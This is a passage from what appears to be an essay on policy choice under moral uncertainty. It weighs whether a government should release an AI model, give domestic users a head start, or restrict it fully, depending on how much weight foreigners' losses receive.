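Officials who disagree about the weight may still be able to agree on an option. At every weight from 0 to 1, the short head start in the table is within 6 units of the best option, while release can be 10 units worse than the best and the full restriction 90. A cautious government that can't settle on a weight has good reason to choose the head start.

If officials can say how likely they think each weight is to be the right one, they can use the average, because an option's score changes in a straight line with the weight. Suppose an official sees a 90 per cent chance that foreigners should count for only 0.02 and a 10 per cent chance that they should count fully. The average weight is 0.118, so the official should prefer release to the full restriction. The same is true for any chance of full impartiality above about 8 per cent. Such a small chance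 is enough because foreigners stand to lose ten times as much from the restriction as the country gains, though a confirmed nationalist might object to letting a view he thinks is probably wrong decide the matter.

Officials can't resolve every kind of moral doubt by averaging weights. They can't average a constraint against serious harm, like the one Quinn's argument calls for, with a low weight, because a constraint isn't a weight.

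A compromise can also be worse than either extreme. If the country's hospitals need four months to install repairs but the head start lasts only two, the country gains nothing and foreigners still lose 12 units. Release is then better at any weight above zero on foreigners' losses. Comparing options across a range of weights does not help when officials disagree about whether a model will mostly help people repair software or make pathogens.

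The choice of range can also decide the answer, as it did in Commey's simulations. If officials consider only weights from 0 to 0.04, the full restriction is best at every weight, and they can truthfully say that their decision doesn't depend on the exact one. The legislature could prevent this by setting the range in public, before anyone knows which model or company it will apply to. Officials would still estimate the gains and harms, but they could no longer pick a weight to suit the decision they wanted.
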